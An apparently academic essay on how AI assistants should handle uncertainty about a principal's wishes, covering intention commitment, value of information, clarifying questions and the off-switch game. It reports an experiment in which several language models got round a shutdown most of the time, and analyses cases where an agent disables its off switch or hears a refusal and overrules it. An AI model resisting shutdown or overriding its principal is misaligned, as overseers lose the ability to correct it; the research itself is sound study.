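*Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions* (1992), a comment on Bratman's work, argues that the stability of intentions can simply be a by-product of scheduling. Any system whose reasoning takes time has to decide when to reason, so it can't constantly reconsider everything. A full-credence agent could decide by comparing expected values. If there is a 1 per cent chance that reconsidering would lead to a plan worth 20 more, reconsidering is worth 0.2, and the agent should carry on if it would lose 0.5 through the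 delay. After the principal writes "wait, I still need those", the chance of finding a better plan might be 90 per cent, which would make reconsidering worth 18.

Bratman's argument therefore supports sticking to a plan, however the agent chose it. For example, an assistant can weigh every hypothesis about what its principal wants, choose archiving, and then stick to that plan.

#### When to drop an intention

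Rao and Georgeff (1991) developed a formal logic for agents that have beliefs, desires and intentions, in which a designer can specify how persistent an intention should be. Their paper, *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguishes three strategies:

- An agent with **blind** commitment keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved it.
- An agent with **single-minded** commitment also drops an intention if it stops believing that it can achieve it.
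- An agent with **open-minded** commitment also drops an intention if it no longer has the goal behind it.

Suppose three assistants are deleting files when the principal writes that the files are still needed. The blindly committed assistant deletes the rest. The single-minded one does too, because deleting them is still possible. It would stop if it lost access to the folder, but not because the principal objects. The open-minded assistant stops if the message changes its goal.

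Of the three kinds of commitment, only open-minded commitment suits an agent whose principal may correct it, and it works only if the agent still gives some probability to the other hypotheses. An open-minded assistant that had forgotten the alternatives to deletion would keep its goal and delete the files.

#### Bold and cautious agents

Bratman conjectured in 1992 that designers of AI planners might do well to judge policies for reconsidering plans by their overall consequences, though he preferred a more restricted approach for people. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff had already compared such policies in experiments published in 1991. They used a version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points from holes that appear and disappear. Bold agents finished one plan before making another, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step.

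Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time, because they noticed sooner when a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a more complicated Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and earned more for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. The experiment covered 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. On average, the most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every rate of change, but the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest or fastest rate.

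As the world changed faster, the advantage of commitment grew, peaked and then shrank. Pollack explains that in a slow world there is usually enough time to think, so saving time is worth little. In a faster world, time spent thinking hurts performance more, but so does missing a good opportunity. In the fastest world, both agents failed at almost everything. Pollack's filtering strategy makes an exception for options that seem important enough, which may help explain why the least committed agent never performed best.

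These experiments are good evidence that an agent can reconsider too often. They are much weaker evidence for acting on a doubtful hypothesis about a principal, because a Tileworld agent knows what earns points. A Tileworld agent can also abandon one hole and go to another, whereas an assistant can't undo a deletion by changing its plan.

### When the average is all an agent needs

In some problems, an agent loses nothing by acting as though its best estimate were certain. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. Herbert Simon and Henri Theil proved early versions of it in the 1950s.

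Suppose a robot has to put a cup down where its principal wants it, at an unknown distance $\theta$ along a table. The cost of putting it at $a$ is the square of the error. If the robot's estimate of $\theta$ has mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected cost is

$$E[(a-\theta)^2] = (a-m)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The robot can't change $\sigma^2$, so it should put the cup at $m$, however uncertain it is. If its uncertainty is Gaussian (a bell curve), $m$ is also the most likely value of $\theta$, so a best-hypothesis agent and a full-credence agent would put the cup in the same place.

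The result extends to long sequences of actions. Let $x_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, such as the position and speed of a robot arm, and let $u_t$ be the robot's action. The dynamics are linear if

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are known matrices and $w_t$ is random noise. If the costs are quadratic in the state and the action, and the noise in both the movement and the sensors is Gaussian, the best action is

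$$u_t = -K_t\hat{x}_t.$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the mean estimate of the state, and $K_t$ is the same matrix the robot would use if it knew the state exactly. The same matrix works because the true state is the estimate plus an error that averages zero. With quadratic costs, the error adds a separate term to the expected cost, as $\sigma^2$ did for the cup. With linear dynamics, an action shifts the true state and the estimate by the same amount, so no action can make the error larger or smaller. The robot therefore has no reason to be cautious or to experiment.

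The robot still needs to remember how uncertain it is. If it gets a new measurement $y$ of where the principal wants the cup, and the measurement noise has variance $\tau^2$, its new mean is

$$m + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}(y-m).$$

If a robot set $\sigma^2$ to 0, it would never change its estimate again, whatever it measured. So certainty equivalence justifies ignoring uncertainty when choosing an action, but not when learning from evidence.

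The file example doesn't meet the conditions, for three reasons. Deletion, archiving and renaming are separate options, so the assistant can't act on an average of them. It can look up when someone last opened a file, so its actions do affect how much it knows. Some mistakes would also do much more harm than others.

Which error is worse matters even when the assistant can average the possible answers. Suppose the principal wants files deleted once they pass a certain age, and the assistant's estimate of that age is a bell curve with a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 1 year. If the harm from an error in either direction is proportional to its square, the assistant should delete everything older than 5 years. But if the harm is proportional to the error itself, and setting the age a year too low is 25 times as bad as setting it a year too high, the assistant should accept only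 a 1-in-26 chance of setting it too low. That means deleting files older than about 6.8 years, or about 8.5 years if the standard deviation were 2 years.

Certainty equivalence therefore justifies acting on a single estimate in tasks such as steering an arm to one target, where small errors in either direction are about equally bad. An agent that is 60% confident its principal wants files deleted can't justify deleting them on this basis.

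### Letting the principal check one statement

A principal can easily correct an agent that commits to one hypothesis, by reading "I think you want these files deleted" and replying "no, I don't". A list of 300 hypotheses with their credences would be much harder to check. Even with only three hypotheses, the principal couldn't predict from the credences alone what an agent that weighs them all would do, because its choice also depends on the payoffs of each action. People in the robot-grasping study felt less in control when the robot weighed every goal, although they may have disliked its movements for other reasons.

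Stating a single hypothesis also lets the principal correct it. If the assistant says only that it will archive the files, a principal who finds that acceptable may never learn that the assistant thinks they probably want the files deleted. That misunderstanding could cause problems on the next job.

However, the assistant can state a hypothesis without acting on it. It could write, "I think you probably want these files deleted, but I'm not sure, so I'll archive them." The principal can check this as easily as the flat statement "you want these files deleted", and also learns both what the assistant thinks and what it will do. It is also more honest, since the flat statement would leave out a 40 per cent chance of being wrong and might discourage the principal from checking.

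The best-hypothesis agent is not always more predictable, either. Suppose the assistant's credence in deletion varies while it divides the rest three to one between archiving and renaming. A best-hypothesis agent switches from archiving to deleting when its credence in deletion passes 3/7, or about 0.43, so one small clue could change what happens to every file. A full-credence agent archives at any credence in deletion below about 0.97, so a principal could predict what it would do without ever seeing its credences.

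Predictability is thus a good reason for an agent to summarise its uncertainty in a sentence or two and announce its plan before carrying it out. The agent should still keep its credences, because it will need them if the principal rejects the plan.

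## When the agent asks what the principal wants

Before touching the old project files, the assistant could ask whether its principal wants them deleted, archived or renamed. If the answer is clear and truthful, the assistant will do what the principal wants, which scores 10 under every hypothesis. Archiving without asking has an expected score of 8, so the answer raises the expected score by 2. A full-credence agent therefore asks whenever the penalty for asking is less than 2.

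This figure of 2 is the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do by learning something before it acts, leaving aside any drawbacks of finding it out.

### Why a free answer is worth having

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, the value of information is never negative. If $e$ ranges over the possible answers, his theorem is

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_h P(h\mid e)\,U(a,h)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_h P(h)\,U(a,h).$$

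The right-hand side is what the agent expects to get if it chooses now. The left-hand side is what it expects to get if it hears the answer, updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses.

The proof is short. Let $a_0$ be the action that looks best now. It will still be available after the answer, so whatever the agent then chooses will be at least as good as $a_0$ by its new credences. Averaging over the possible answers gives

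$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_h P(h\mid e)\,U(a,h)\;\ge\;\sum_e P(e)\sum_h P(h\mid e)\,U(a_0,h)=\sum_h P(h)\,U(a_0,h),$$

and the last expression is what the agent expects from choosing now. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey also had it, in a note he never published.

The theorem is about expectations, so a true answer can still make things worse. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives an example about the weather. Someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. They plan to stay in, since going out is worth only 7 on average. Then they learn that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so they go, but it is windy and they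 get 6 instead of 8. The theorem still holds because the gains from true answers outweigh losses like this on average.

The case for asking depends on several conditions. The agent must maximise expected value and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. The answer must be true, and exactly one of the possible answers must be true in any situation. Getting the answer must take no time or other resources, and it must leave the agent's options and payoffs as they were. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that even this last condition may fail, because an assistant's proposal might change what its principal wants.

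Ordinary replies often break the last condition. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A bet pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't. Without asking, a listener should decline, because the bet loses a third of a unit on average. But a listener who takes either reply at face value raises their credence in teal to a half and accepts the bet every time, so they would do better not to ask. If they knew how the owner chose what to say, they would know that "teal or ochre" means ochre, and the reply would be useful. An assistant that questions a principal who gives vague answers therefore needs a good estimate of what the principal would be likely to say for each thing they might want.

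### Whether an agent that has committed can still ask

An agent that takes the deletion hypothesis as given sees no value in asking. It expects to be told "delete them" and score 10, and it expects the same 10 if it deletes the files without asking, so it won't ask if asking lowers its score at all. Yet by its own credences, its expected score is −16 if it deletes at once and 10 if it asks first, a gain of 26 from asking. The full-credence agent would gain only 2, but it would accept a small penalty in order to ask.

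The agent gets into this position by using the same hypothesis to decide both what to do with the files and whether to ask. Acceptance can vary with context, as Bratman argues, so the assistant could instead accept the deletion hypothesis when it handles the files and go back to its credences when it considers asking. Ling and colleagues' shopping assistant works in a similar way, committing to one item only when it stops asking questions.

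If asking reduces the payoff by 1, an assistant built this way asks, as the full-credence agent does, and both end up with 9. If asking reduces the payoff by 5, the full-credence agent archives the files and gets 8, while the other assistant asks and gets 5. That is still much better than −16, so most of the harm done by committing disappears when asking reduces the payoff only slightly and the principal is there to answer. However, an assistant that has calculated the −16 has no good reason to delete the files if the principal doesn't reply.

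Partial answers can hurt an agent that still acts on its best hypothesis. Suppose its credences are 0.35 for deletion, 0.4 for archiving and 0.25 for renaming. Without asking, it archives the files, for an expected payoff of 7.3. If it asks only "Do you want these files archived?" and the principal truthfully says no, deletion becomes the most likely hypothesis, at about 0.58. The agent then deletes the files, for an expected payoff of about −36. Averaged over both replies, the expected payoff from asking is −17.5. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to agents that use the answer to maximise expected value.

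### Believing an answer while looking for it

Committing to an answer may conflict more deeply with asking for it. Friedman (2019) argues in *Inquiry and Belief* that nobody should inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it. On her account, performing certain actions counts as inquiring only if the person also has an attitude, such as curiosity or wondering, that aims at settling the question.

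Her main example is the fictional detective Inspector Morse. An old enemy plants false memories in his mind, and he wakes up convinced that he shot a doctor the night before. To avoid suspicion, he does everything a detective would do, including visiting the scene, interviewing witnesses and taking notes, but he isn't wondering who killed the doctor. If he wondered about that while fully aware of what he believed, he would seem badly confused.

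Friedman accepts double-checking, but she thinks a fully rational person who wants to check an answer stops believing it first, at least for the moment. This also explains why a surgeon who ought to check the details of an operation again shouldn't yet believe she has them right. In a similar case from Huang, someone believes the first metro leaves at 6 a.m., but reopens the question and checks the timetable because they have an early flight.

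Friedman concludes that belief settles a question but credence, however high, does not. Someone who hasn't seen how four fair coins landed should have a credence of 0.9375 that they didn't all land heads, but can still reasonably wonder whether they did and go and look. Adding more coins can bring the credence arbitrarily close to 1, and it would still be reasonable to look.

Pautz (2015), in *Comments on Jane Friedman, “Inquiry and Belief”*, disagrees, arguing that people can rationally inquire into a question when they already believe an answer. He imagines a boy who believes in God because the adults around him do, and who reads philosophy to find out whether he is right. Pautz finds nothing irrational in the boy continuing to believe and pray as he reads, because someone who has a belief can still seek knowledge, which is better. He suggests instead that people shouldn't inquire into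 a question when they know that they already know the answer. Beddor (2024), in *Inquiry beyond knowledge*, argues that inquiry aims at credences with the greatest epistemic value, rather than at knowledge. On that view, someone who knows the answer without being certain of it could still gain from inquiring.

The file assistant can avoid this dispute if it has accepted the deletion hypothesis without believing it. Friedman says that when acceptance differs from belief, whether it settles a question depends on the details of the account of acceptance. On Cohen's account it doesn't seem to, because the lawyer in his example could still wonder whether her client is guilty. An assistant that outright believes the hypothesis could satisfy Friedman by marking the question as open before it asks. A program can do this easily, provided that something prompts it to.

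### Why weighing every hypothesis doesn't guarantee a question

An agent can use its full credences and still never ask. Hindsight optimisation, the method behind the robot that helped people spear food, weighs every goal but assumes that all uncertainty will disappear at the next step. Suppose the file assistant used this method, and that asking reduces the value of the outcome by 1, while waiting a minute doesn't reduce it. The assistant would value archiving now at 8, asking at 9 and waiting at 10, because it expects to know the answer in a minute anyway. So it would wait, and a minute later it would do the same calculation and wait again.

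Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight optimisation does badly when an agent has to seek information. They chose it partly because a person steering a robot arm constantly provides evidence, so the robot can learn the goal without seeking it out. The file assistant's principal may say nothing more after the first instruction, so relying on hindsight optimisation would be a serious fault in that assistant.

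#### Agents that would pay not to know

Some agents can rationally refuse information even when it is free. Pettigrew shows this with a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Someone holds one of 100 lottery tickets and has to choose between A and B or, in a separate decision, between C and D.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| B | £1m | £0 | £5m |
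| C | £0 | £1m | £1m |
| D | £0 | £0 | £5m |

Many people prefer A to B because A is a sure thing, but prefer D to C, where neither option is sure. Suppose they can find out whether their number is above 89 before they choose. If it isn't, their choice makes no difference. If it is, A becomes the same as C, and B the same as D. If they would then gamble on the £5m, they would be giving up A, which they now prefer in the first decision. If they would then take the £1m, they would be giving up D, which they now prefer in the second. So in one of the two decisions, finding out could only lead them away from the option they now prefer, and they would pay not to find out.

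Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows preferences like these because it lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. Neth explains that such agents avoid information because they also give extra weight to the risk that true evidence will mislead them. Agents with imprecise credences can also avoid information. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to these agents under the plausible decision theories for them. One such theory evaluates each option by its lowest expected value over all the credences that the evidence allows.

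Neither attitude gives an agent a reason to avoid asking the original question about the files. A complete and truthful answer guarantees a payoff of 10, and no action can score higher under any hypothesis. There is therefore no bad outcome to give extra weight to, and it doesn't matter how vague the credences are. These agents might refuse only partial answers that leave them uncertain, such as whether the principal wants the files archived.

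Agents that doubt their own updating are another matter. Neth argues that a sufficiently advanced AI agent should give some probability to failing to update by Bayes' rule, since exact updating is often too hard to compute and any physical system can malfunction. Any such probability, however small, is enough to make refusing free information the best choice in some situation. Suppose there is a chance $q$ that, whatever the principal says, the file assistant will come away convinced that it should delete the files. Asking is then worth

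$$10(1-q) - 16q = 10 - 26q,$$

which is less than the 8 for archiving at once if $q$ is above 1/13, or about 0.077. An assistant that unreliable should archive the files without asking. (Obeying whatever the principal decides is different from learning from it, and would avoid this problem if the assistant could do it reliably.)

### What to ask, and how much to pay

Asking takes up the principal's time and delays the job. Pettigrew advises subtracting these losses from the value of the answer and comparing the result with everything else the agent could do. The file assistant might learn enough without asking, by checking when anyone last opened the files. A question can be worth more if its answer will be useful again. If the losses from asking come to 5, asking isn't worth it for one clean-up but is for three, provided that the principal's wishes stay the same and the assistant remembers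 the answer.

A more confident agent can gain just as much from an answer as a less confident one. Suppose the assistant's credence that the principal wants deletion rises, while it splits the rest three to one between archiving and renaming. The answer is worth 2 at credences of both 0.6 and 0.96, because the best action without asking is worth 8 in both cases. The answer's value starts to fall only above 63/65, where deleting becomes the best action, and is 0.65 at a credence of 0.99. So an assistant that stopped asking once its credence reached 0.8 would miss questions that were well worth asking.

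Calculating the value of every possible question takes a lot of work, so designers often choose questions by information gain. This is the amount by which an agent expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty, as measured by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_h P(h)\log_2 P(h).$$

At the original credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the assistant's entropy is about 1.30 bits. It would be 0 if the assistant were certain. Here is how four questions compare at those credences.

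| Question | Information gain (bits) | Expected payoff after the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the three do you want? | 1.30 | 10 | 2 |
| Do you want the files deleted? | 0.97 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| Do you want them archived? | 0.88 | 8 | 0 |
| Do you only want them renamed? | 0.47 | 8.8 | 0.8 |

The assistant would gain nearly twice as much information by asking about archiving as by asking about renaming, but the answer would be useless because the assistant would archive the files either way. Information gain doesn't measure payoffs, so an agent that uses it to choose questions may ask about differences that don't affect what it should do.

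#### Training a model to ask useful questions

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to ask questions on behalf of an agent doing simulated customer-service jobs. Each time the agent uses a tool, such as an order database, the small model sees the result and either asks the user a question or stays silent. During training, its reward for asking question $Q$ and getting answer $A$ was

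$$R = \frac{1}{L}\bigl[\log P(g^{*}\mid x,Q,A) - \log P(g^{*}\mid x)\bigr],$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far and $g^{*}$ is a written description, $L$ tokens long, of what the user really wants. The model therefore earns a reward if the exchange makes the true goal more probable by its own estimate. Silence earns 0, which is better than asking a question that only adds confusion. The simulated user gave useful details only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the model could have earned rewards with generic ones.

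Deng and colleagues trained the model on retail jobs only, then tested it with five different agents on 115 new retail jobs and 50 airline jobs. The average success rate rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent. The model asked 1.2 questions per job, and each job took 0.3 extra steps. Most of the gain came from the airline jobs, where the success rate rose by 5.4 percentage points, or fewer than three extra successes per agent. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per job and slightly lowered the average success rate.

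In a separate test with one agent, the success rate fell from 15.4 to 13.2 per cent when the small model was trained to ask questions that another language model rated highly. Training it on information gain instead raised the rate from 15.4 to 17.8 per cent. But the same agent succeeded only 18 per cent of the time when it had a full description of the user's wishes from the start. Most of its failures were therefore not caused by missing information about what the user wanted, and even perfect answers to its questions would have helped little.

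Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions an agent could ask. Average success peaked at over 21 per cent at an intermediate limit, then levelled off or fell as the limit rose. Free answers never harm Good's ideal agent on average. Deng's agents may have done worse because irrelevant exchanges distracted them, which is one way of failing to update properly.

#### Finding out without asking

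A question can interrupt someone who is busy, and a short answer may settle very little. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* points out that "I want oatmeal for breakfast" doesn't tell a robot whether to use milk or water, or which toppings to prepare. The robot in that paper instead chooses moves that lead the person to reveal their goal through their own actions.

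In the cooking task, a person and a robot take turns, and only the person knows which of 30 recipes they are making. The robot considers sequences of up to four moves. It prefers moves that would be useful for many recipes and that lead to a point where the person's next move would depend on the recipe. Suppose the dish could be a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the remaining ingredients but puts nothing in the bowl or the pan. The person then has to decide where the kale goes, which reveals the dish.

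In simulation, a recipe took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. The pair took 0.70 extra steps with this method, 7.02 extra with a method that tried to maximise information gain, and 11.0 extra with one that inferred the recipe from the person's actions without trying to influence them. The latter two methods also rewarded the robot for helping with the most likely recipe, so it often fetched or added the wrong ingredients early on. This result counts against acting on the best hypothesis while the evidence is weak, although the methods also differed in other ways.

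The simulated cooks followed a valid sequence of steps for their recipe and never changed their minds. Real people may be less predictable. The only tests of the cooking method on a real robot were two demonstrations in which one of the researchers played the cook. The method led to one extra step in one demonstration and three in the other, while the alternatives led to between seven and ten.

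## When the agent lets itself be stopped

An assistant that asks its principal a question still decides what to do with the answer, but one that lets its principal stop it leaves the decision to the principal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) found that an agent that wants only what is best for its principal would let itself be stopped only if it is uncertain about what is best and expects the principal to choose fairly well.

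### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only credences about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act in a way that the human can't prevent, for example by disabling its off switch first. The payoff is $U$.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action, for a payoff of $U$, or presses the off switch, for a payoff of 0.

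The robot and the human receive the same payoff, so the robot gains nothing from survival itself. It would disable the switch only if it expected that to benefit the human.

Suppose the human is rational and allows the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0. Deferring then pays $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. Neither acting nor switching off can do better than that, whatever $U$ turns out to be, so

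$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\,0).$$

The robot therefore never loses by deferring. If it gives some probability to $U$ being positive and some to its being negative, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives, however confident the robot is that the action is good. The reasoning resembles Good's theorem, because the human's decision reveals the sign of $U$.

Waiting helps only because the human's choice depends on $U$. If lightning might trip the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. Likewise, a robot that regarded its principal's interventions as random would have no reason to allow them.

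### How much human error the agent tolerates

Neth uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant called Rob has to decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. There is a 0.6 chance that she wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 on average, so deferring to her is worth $0.6 \times 30 = 18$.

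If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90 per cent sure she wants the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 and deferring is worth $0.9 \times 45 = 40.5$. Deferring is still better, but its advantage has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

Neth then supposes that Alice's answer is wrong with probability $e$. Rob might mishear her, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. Let $G$ be the probability that she wants the hotel multiplied by its average benefit if she does, and let $L$ be the probability that she doesn't multiplied by the average loss. Booking at once is worth $G - L$, and deferring is worth $(1-e)G - eL$. As long as booking is better than doing nothing, Rob should defer only if

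$$e < \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

At 60 per cent confidence, $G$ is 18 and $L$ is 8, so Rob should defer unless Alice is wrong more than about 31 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent confidence, $G$ is 40.5 and $L$ is 0.5, and the limit falls to about 1.2 per cent.

The same calculation applies to an agent that has committed to a hypothesis, a case Neth doesn't consider. If Rob accepts that Alice wants the hotel, it ignores every negative value, so $L$ is 0. With the original range, Rob then values booking at 30 and deferring at $30(1-e)$. Rob is indifferent if Alice never makes mistakes, and prefers to book without her if there is any chance that she will. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is certain of the payoff has no reason to defer unless the human is perfectly rational.

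| Rob's view of the booking | Value of booking | Value of deferring if Alice is never wrong | Highest error rate at which deferring is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 (60% sure she wants it) | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 (90% sure) | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 (99% sure) | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |
| 0 to 60 (accepts that she wants it) | 30 | 30 | 0% |

An uncertain agent can have reason to defer even to a human who sometimes makes mistakes. In these examples, the error rate Rob will tolerate falls quickly as he becomes more confident, and it falls to zero if he commits. Committing can leave Rob worse off by his own credences. If he is 60 per cent sure and Alice is wrong 1 per cent of the time, deferring has an expected value of 17.7, but a committed Rob books the hotel, which has an expected value of 10.

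The margin also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose Rob is 90 per cent sure, but an unwanted booking would lose Alice 300 on average instead of 5. $L$ rises to 30, and Rob should defer even if she is wrong 42 per cent of the time. A full-credence agent is therefore more willing to be stopped when a mistake would do more harm, whereas the committed agent's margin stays at zero.

Being unsure what the principal wants doesn't always give the agent a margin, though. Suppose that leaving the old project files alone scores 0, and archiving them scores 8, 10 or 2, depending on the hypothesis. The file assistant is then certain that archiving is better than being stopped, so it has no margin even though it weighs every hypothesis. To have one, it must give some credence to a hypothesis on which archiving does harm. If it had a credence of 0.05 that the principal wants the files left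 where they are, and archiving scored −20 on that hypothesis, its margin would be about 12 per cent.

#### Mistakes that don't matter much

A fixed error rate is probably too pessimistic, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the human allow the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means more random choices. Suppose Rob is 90 per cent sure and $\beta$ is 5. Alice then gives the wrong answer about 6 per cent of the time, five times the limit in the table, but mostly when she hardly cares either way. Deferring is worth about 40.2, so Rob should still do it. A Rob that accepts that she wants the hotel would still book without her, since even a small mistake makes deferring look slightly worse.

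If the robot's credences about $U$ form a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring over the robot's next-best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply the chance of permission rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The term with $\sigma^2$ is the benefit of consulting someone who responds to the facts. The other term is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. If the robot sets $\sigma^2$ to 0, the benefit term becomes zero and only the expected loss remains.

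Sometimes an agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

Making an agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem either. In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful to the human, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

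### Hearing a refusal and overruling it

Neth points out that wanting to learn the principal's decision is different from wanting to obey it. Suppose Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel, and her answers are wrong 2 per cent of the time. Deferring to her is worth about 39.7, slightly less than booking at once. But if Rob can hear her answer and then do what it likes, a no leaves it about 16 per cent sure that she wants the hotel. Booking still has an expected value of 2.8, because she would gain 45 on average if she wants it and lose only 5 if she doesn't. So Rob books the hotel whether she says yes or no.

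This is consistent with Good's theorem, since listening has no benefit here but does no harm. Rob stops deferring at the same error rate at which it would start to ignore a refusal. So in this game, a full-credence agent defers only when hearing the principal's decision would lead it to agree. If it still disagreed after updating its estimate, it would have no reason to defer.

If a best-hypothesis agent has kept its credences and Alice manages to say no before it books, its most likely hypothesis becomes that she doesn't want the hotel, so it doesn't book. It would obey her refusal at any error rate below 10 per cent, whereas the full-credence agent would obey it only below 1.2 per cent. But the best-hypothesis agent sees no reason to wait for her answer, so it is more likely to act before the principal can speak, while the full-credence agent is more likely to hear a refusal and overrule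 it.

Neth worries most about an agent failing to defer when its action is irreversible. For example, a confident agent might try to stop climate change with a plan that permanently turns the sky orange. Even if the agent rarely fails to defer, that may not be good enough, because one failure could be disastrous. Whether it defers also depends on its starting credences, which may be badly wrong.

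Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic about potential catastrophes. He argues that a request to shut down is itself a credible sign that continuing could be catastrophic, especially if people can say how worried they are. An agent that cares about the outcome should therefore often want to stop.

The hotel example supports both of them. If an unwanted booking would lose Alice 300, a refusal that is wrong 2 per cent of the time is more than enough to stop Rob. But Thorstad's argument works only if the agent already gives the catastrophe some credence, because no request can raise a credence of 0.

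Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the instructions told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models completely stopped resisting if someone explained how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening.

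Thorstad notes that the models had a task to finish and no reason to think stopping served any purpose. They may have assumed that the user wanted the problems solved above all else. The results don't show whether the models considered any other hypothesis.

### When the agent knows something the principal doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that an agent may do better by not deferring, even if the human is perfectly rational.

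In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code scores 0, and running it scores as follows.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
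| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the user can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. The user then does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. Legacy code is worth running on average and can't do much harm, so the pair can do better if the assistant runs it without asking and asks only about modern code. The user still says yes only on version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to 1.75.

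The assistant could avoid this choice by saying which type of code it has written. The user would then know everything and could approve exactly the right cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. So can an agent that knows nothing relevant beyond what the human knows.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant of the example, the operating system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the user sees only the first digit, the assistant does best by asking every time, for an average payoff of 1. If the user sees the full version number, the assistant does best by running one type of code without asking, for an average payoff of about 1.33. Letting the agent send a few more messages can also make it defer less if it still can't tell the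 human everything it knows.

Less deference is an improvement when measured by the game's payoffs. Garber and colleagues are still concerned, because those payoffs may omit some of what people care about. Their paper also does not settle how often such cases arise in practice.

### An agent that keeps only its best estimate

The hotel example assumes the agent's credences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a robot that has to form its credences from a person's choices. The person compares pairs of options and sometimes picks the worse one, usually when the two are close in value. The robot uses these choices to estimate how much the person values each option. It then proposes a new option and can carry it out, do nothing, or let the person decide.

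They prove that if the person makes mistakes of this kind and the robot has no uncertainty, deferring is never the best choice. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 choices each. A robot that kept only its most probable estimate, as a best-hypothesis agent would, never deferred. Robots that kept an approximate range of estimates sometimes deferred and did much better than the robot with no uncertainty, with little difference between the approximations.

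If communicating with the person lowers the payoff at all, a robot that is certain about what the person wants won't defer to them, even if they never make mistakes. For the same reason, a file assistant that assumes the user wants the files deleted won't ask about them.

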